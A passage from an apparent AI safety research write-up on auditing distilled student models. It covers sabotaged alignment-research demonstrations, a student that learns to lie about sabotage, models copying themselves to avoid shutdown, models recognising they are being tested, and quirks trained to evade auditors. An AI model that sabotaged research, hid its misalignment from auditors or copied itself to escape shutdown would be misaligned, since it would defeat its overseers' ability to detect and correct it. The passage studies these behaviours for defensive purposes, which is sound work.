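Greenblatt's 2025 proposal for Redwood Research includes a way to use the student to find bad demonstrations that the filters missed. Suppose these include subtly sabotaged alignment research. At the start of distillation, the student is honest but too weak to understand the sabotage. By the end, it understands the sabotage well enough to imitate it, but may have become a schemer that lies about it. At some point in between, it may understand what is wrong with a demonstration and still be willing to say so.

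For this to work, the bad demonstrations must be the only cause of serious misalignment. Greenblatt suggests three ways to improve the odds:

- Put the demonstrations most likely to be bad near the end of training, so that the student understands more before it learns from them.
- Train the student to be honest, including about things in the demonstrations that it did not understand until it trained on them.
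- Ask the questions in a format very unlike the demonstrations, so that the student is less likely to answer as the teacher would.

The rise and fall in confessions gives this idea some indirect support, since those students seem to have learned their quirk before they learned to hide it. But describing a quirk is easier than explaining subtle sabotage. An honest student might also fail to report the sabotage, for example because the student answers as it thinks a human would.

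Greenblatt doubts that such a detection would convince sceptics by itself, because the supporting evidence would be complicated and hard to check. It would be more persuasive if people could see what was wrong with a demonstration once the student had pointed it out. Even if others remained unconvinced, the developer could remove the demonstration and distil again.

### What a clean audit shows

A student can pass an audit because it failed to notice an opportunity to misbehave that a more capable student might notice. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which models could copy themselves elsewhere before a shutdown. Several did not notice that the shutdown would interrupt their work, so they never considered copying themselves and got a perfect safety score.

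A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found no research sabotage in its tests, but when prompted, the models could reliably tell alignment tests from ordinary use. The tests therefore could not establish whether the models behaved well for this reason.

Going back to a checkpoint from before reinforcement learning reduces this risk but may not remove it. Heidari and colleagues found that the base versions of two Olmo models already represented test prompts and ordinary prompts differently, and that the difference became clearer with later training. However, deceiving an auditor would take much more than representing this difference.

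A clean result usually says more about the student than about the teacher. Let $m$ be the initial probability that the teacher is misaligned, $t$ the probability that its misalignment passes to the student, and $d$ the probability that the audit detects a misaligned student. If the teacher is the only possible source of misalignment and the audit never gives a false alarm, then after a clean audit

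$$P(\text{teacher misaligned}) = \frac{m(1-td)}{1-mtd}, \qquad P(\text{student misaligned}) = \frac{mt(1-d)}{1-mtd}.$$

With invented values of $m = 0.3$, $t = 0.6$ and $d = 0.65$, a clean audit lowers the probability of misalignment from 18% to about 7% for the student, but only from 30% to 21% for the teacher. If the student hides its misalignment perfectly, $d$ is zero and neither probability changes.

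The developer therefore needs an estimate of $d$, and results from other models may be misleading. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, auditing agents identified a model's quirk in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, averaged over the available tools. The difference came from how the models had learned their quirks and been trained to hide them.

A better approach is to test the whole procedure on a teacher whose hidden behaviour the developer already knows. The developer can train a copy of the real teacher to cheat in a particular situation and deny it, distil that copy in the same way, and give the resulting student to auditors who do not know about the cheating. If the auditors miss it, a clean audit of the real student is weak evidence that the student is safe.
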